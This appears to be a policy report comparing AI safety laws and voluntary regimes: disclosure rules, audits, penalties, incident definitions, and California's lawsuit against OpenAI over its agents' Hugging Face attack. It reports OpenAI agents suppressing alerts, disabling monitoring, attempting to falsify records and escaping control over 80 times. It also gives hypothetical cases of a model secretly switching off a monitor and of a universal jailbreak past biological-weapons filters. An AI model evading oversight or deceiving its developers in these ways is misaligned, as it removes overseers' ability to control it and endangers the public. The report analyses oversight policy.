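The redaction rule has limited effect because the law requires only summaries of risk assessments, and a company can leave a finding out of a summary without redacting anything. Suppose a developer ran twelve tests of its safeguards, failed two, and wrote that the safeguards "performed well overall". The rule would not require it to justify the omission. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so lawyers could dispute whether this summary broke the law.

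Signatories of the EU code can remove details from their public summaries if publishing those details would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to justify each cut to readers. But the AI Office has the longer report, so at least one outside body can compare the two versions.

### Compulsory checks and penalties

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Every year, each large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls. This requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier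 AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the requirement to have a safety framework also starts in 2028, although other parts of the law apply a year earlier.

The auditor must have technical expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Unlike accounting, AI auditing doesn't have such standards yet, so the first auditors will have to work out much of the method themselves. Like Anthropic's yearly procedural audit, these audits could give a clean result to a company with a lax framework.

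A compliance audit could still catch many failures, such as a promised test that nobody ran or a late incident report. It might also have revealed that Anthropic had left filters off its human feedback platforms for nearly a year.

The EU code requires signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test the model itself, unless it is about as safe as a model they have already assessed or they can't find anyone suitable after a proper search. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, test a model directly or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. SB 53 does not give California's emergency office the power to test models.

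Maximum penalties also differ widely. California's is $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it, and only large developers are liable, although smaller developers above the computing threshold must also publish basic reports and disclose incidents. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's limit for these developers is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million.

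### California prepares a market for auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills about the people who do audits. Neither makes an AI developer hire one.

California's SB 813 covers "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risk. The state's Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how auditors can apply for this designation, what qualifies them and when they lose it. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to use one of these organisations or undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, also calls the framework voluntary.

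A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This rules out the crudest form of corruption but keeps the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The organisations must report each year on their methods, funding and conflicts of interest, but they don't have to report what they found at any company.

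AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody can sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering. SB 813 uses that term for an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and sign a statement that they followed the rules. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

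An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. The longer ban would have been useful in a field with a few hundred specialists and a few very rich employers.

Together, the two laws should make it easier to tell a competent auditor from an incompetent one, which will matter more if California follows Illinois and makes audits compulsory. But Illinois developers need auditors from January 2028, a year before California's register has to open.

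### The White House Accord and the British system

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The companies can't be taken to court for ignoring it, and it sets no terms for the auditor's access, independence or right to publish. OpenAI could therefore count its four evaluator agreements towards the accord, and another company could count a private letter to its board from an accountancy firm it hired.

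The British system is also voluntary, so a company can refuse to be checked by AISI. Companies that take part get a more serious check than the accord requires, since the accord lets them choose a weak auditor. AISI has expert staff and publishes some of its findings.

### One safeguard failure under each regime

Suppose that on 1 March 2028 a large developer finds a universal jailbreak that almost always gets past a new model's filters against biological weapons. The model isn't on sale, but several hundred of the company's researchers already use it. The company fixes most of the problem and releases the model on 1 June, and nobody is harmed.

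| Regime | On discovery in March | During internal use | At release in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Nothing | Possibly a confidential summary to the state | Public summary of the risk assessment |
| New York | Nothing | Nothing public | Public summary, much as in California |
| Illinois | Nothing | Possibly a confidential summary to the state | Public summary; the yearly auditor may examine how the company responded |
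| EU | Nothing | Nothing public | Detailed report to the AI Office; possibly a public summary |
| White House Accord | Nothing | Nothing | Whatever the company chooses |
| UK | Nothing | AISI may know, if the company invited it to test | AISI may publish its own results |

The public learns nothing in March because the failure isn't a "critical safety incident". California recognises four kinds:

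- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually come about
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The fourth kind doesn't require any harm, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A jailbreak that human testers find fits none of the four kinds. Anthropic's missing filters probably wouldn't have counted either, unless somebody had used the gap to cause catastrophic harm.

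In June, the company has to summarise its assessment and the results. It could describe the jailbreak and the repair, or report only how the repaired filters performed. If part of the weakness remains, leaving it out might make the summary misleading. But an outsider would struggle to notice the omission, because only the company knows what it found in March.

The outcome changes if the model itself caused the failure. If, for example, it switched off a monitor during ordinary research and hid this from the engineers, and the company judged that catastrophic risk had materially increased, California would get a report within 15 days. The incident would be included in anonymised annual figures, probably published in January 2029, and the public couldn't tell which company was involved.

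SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage safety risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. This protection doesn't cover disclosures to the press.

### Early enforcement in California

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed in February that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said it had complied. No penalty seems to have followed, and an outside group could not bring a case itself.

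The attack on Hugging Face led to a much larger case. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) lists two statutes on its cover. Both are much older than SB 53, and neither is specific to AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other statute lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, which is something that harms or endangers a whole community.

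Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people about how carefully it tested its models and that its unsafe testing put the public at risk. SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for this case because its definition of loss of control requires death or injury, and the attack caused neither. The state could argue that the agents tried to falsify records as a deception to avoid monitoring, but it would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

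The older laws also offer broader remedies. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The complaint also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Eighty violations by each of the two named defendants would total only $400,000, so the court order would probably matter far more than the fine.

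The number 80 comes from Bonta's statement that the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents", quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK explains that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, so the incidents were not necessarily all attacks on other companies. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that some may have been minor, but the state says it can't tell how serious they were because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about them.

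California had subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence. In the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta says the company responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is accurate, the researchers OpenAI invited from METR and Redwood saw far more of its evidence than the state obtained by subpoena.

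OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. He pointed to its technical report, the independent report and its stronger safeguards, and said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Anthropic's models and AISI's tests had caused similar incidents, which partly supports his point about other labs but doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own testing. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

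### Liability, disclosure and record-keeping

OpenAI published more about the attack than the law required, and Bonta used some of its publications against it. AP reports that he cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that their company should publish less.

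Withholding results also carries legal risks, however. Bonta complains of OpenAI's "lack of transparency" too, and a state that suspects a company of hiding something can demand its private records. If a damaging record exists, a company may do better to publish it with an explanation than to have a prosecutor reveal it, though it would be more worrying if the company never created the record.

A made-up example shows when that would pay. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and a 20% chance that the flaw causes an accident if nobody repairs it. If an accident would cost the company $100 million in damages, the expected cost without a test is 10% × 20% × $100 million, or $2 million.

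Now suppose the company runs a test that is certain to find the flaw, but the repair only halves the chance of an accident. A court would also triple the damages because the company knew about the flaw. The expected cost becomes 10% × 10% × $300 million, or $3 million. Testing makes the public safer but leaves the company $1 million worse off, even if the test and the repair are free.

This result holds only if the repair is partial. A complete repair would bring the expected cost to zero, so the company would test. Repairs to AI safeguards are often incomplete, unlike many repairs to ordinary software, so this problem is probably worse for AI than for most products. The problem would also disappear if the damages were the same whether or not the company knew, because testing would then cut the expected cost to $1 million.

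Lawmakers can instead penalise a company for not testing. In the example, the expected penalty would have to exceed $1 million to deter the company from skipping the test. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so even if detection were certain, the maximum fine would only cancel out the company's gain. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to run any specific tests, so a company that skips one breaks the law only if it promised that test in its own framework.

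SB 53's duty to keep records is also narrow. Companies must keep what they redact from published documents, but they do not have to keep, for example, the agents' transcripts that the investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on. Requiring companies to keep test and monitoring records for several years would help investigators and future auditors, and would make it harder for a company to claim that it did not know about a problem.

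SB 813 gives companies a modest reason to have their AI systems audited. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The company can show the court that it had its work checked, but it can't use the audit as a complete defence. The audit could also help the plaintiff if the auditor found a problem and the company ignored it.
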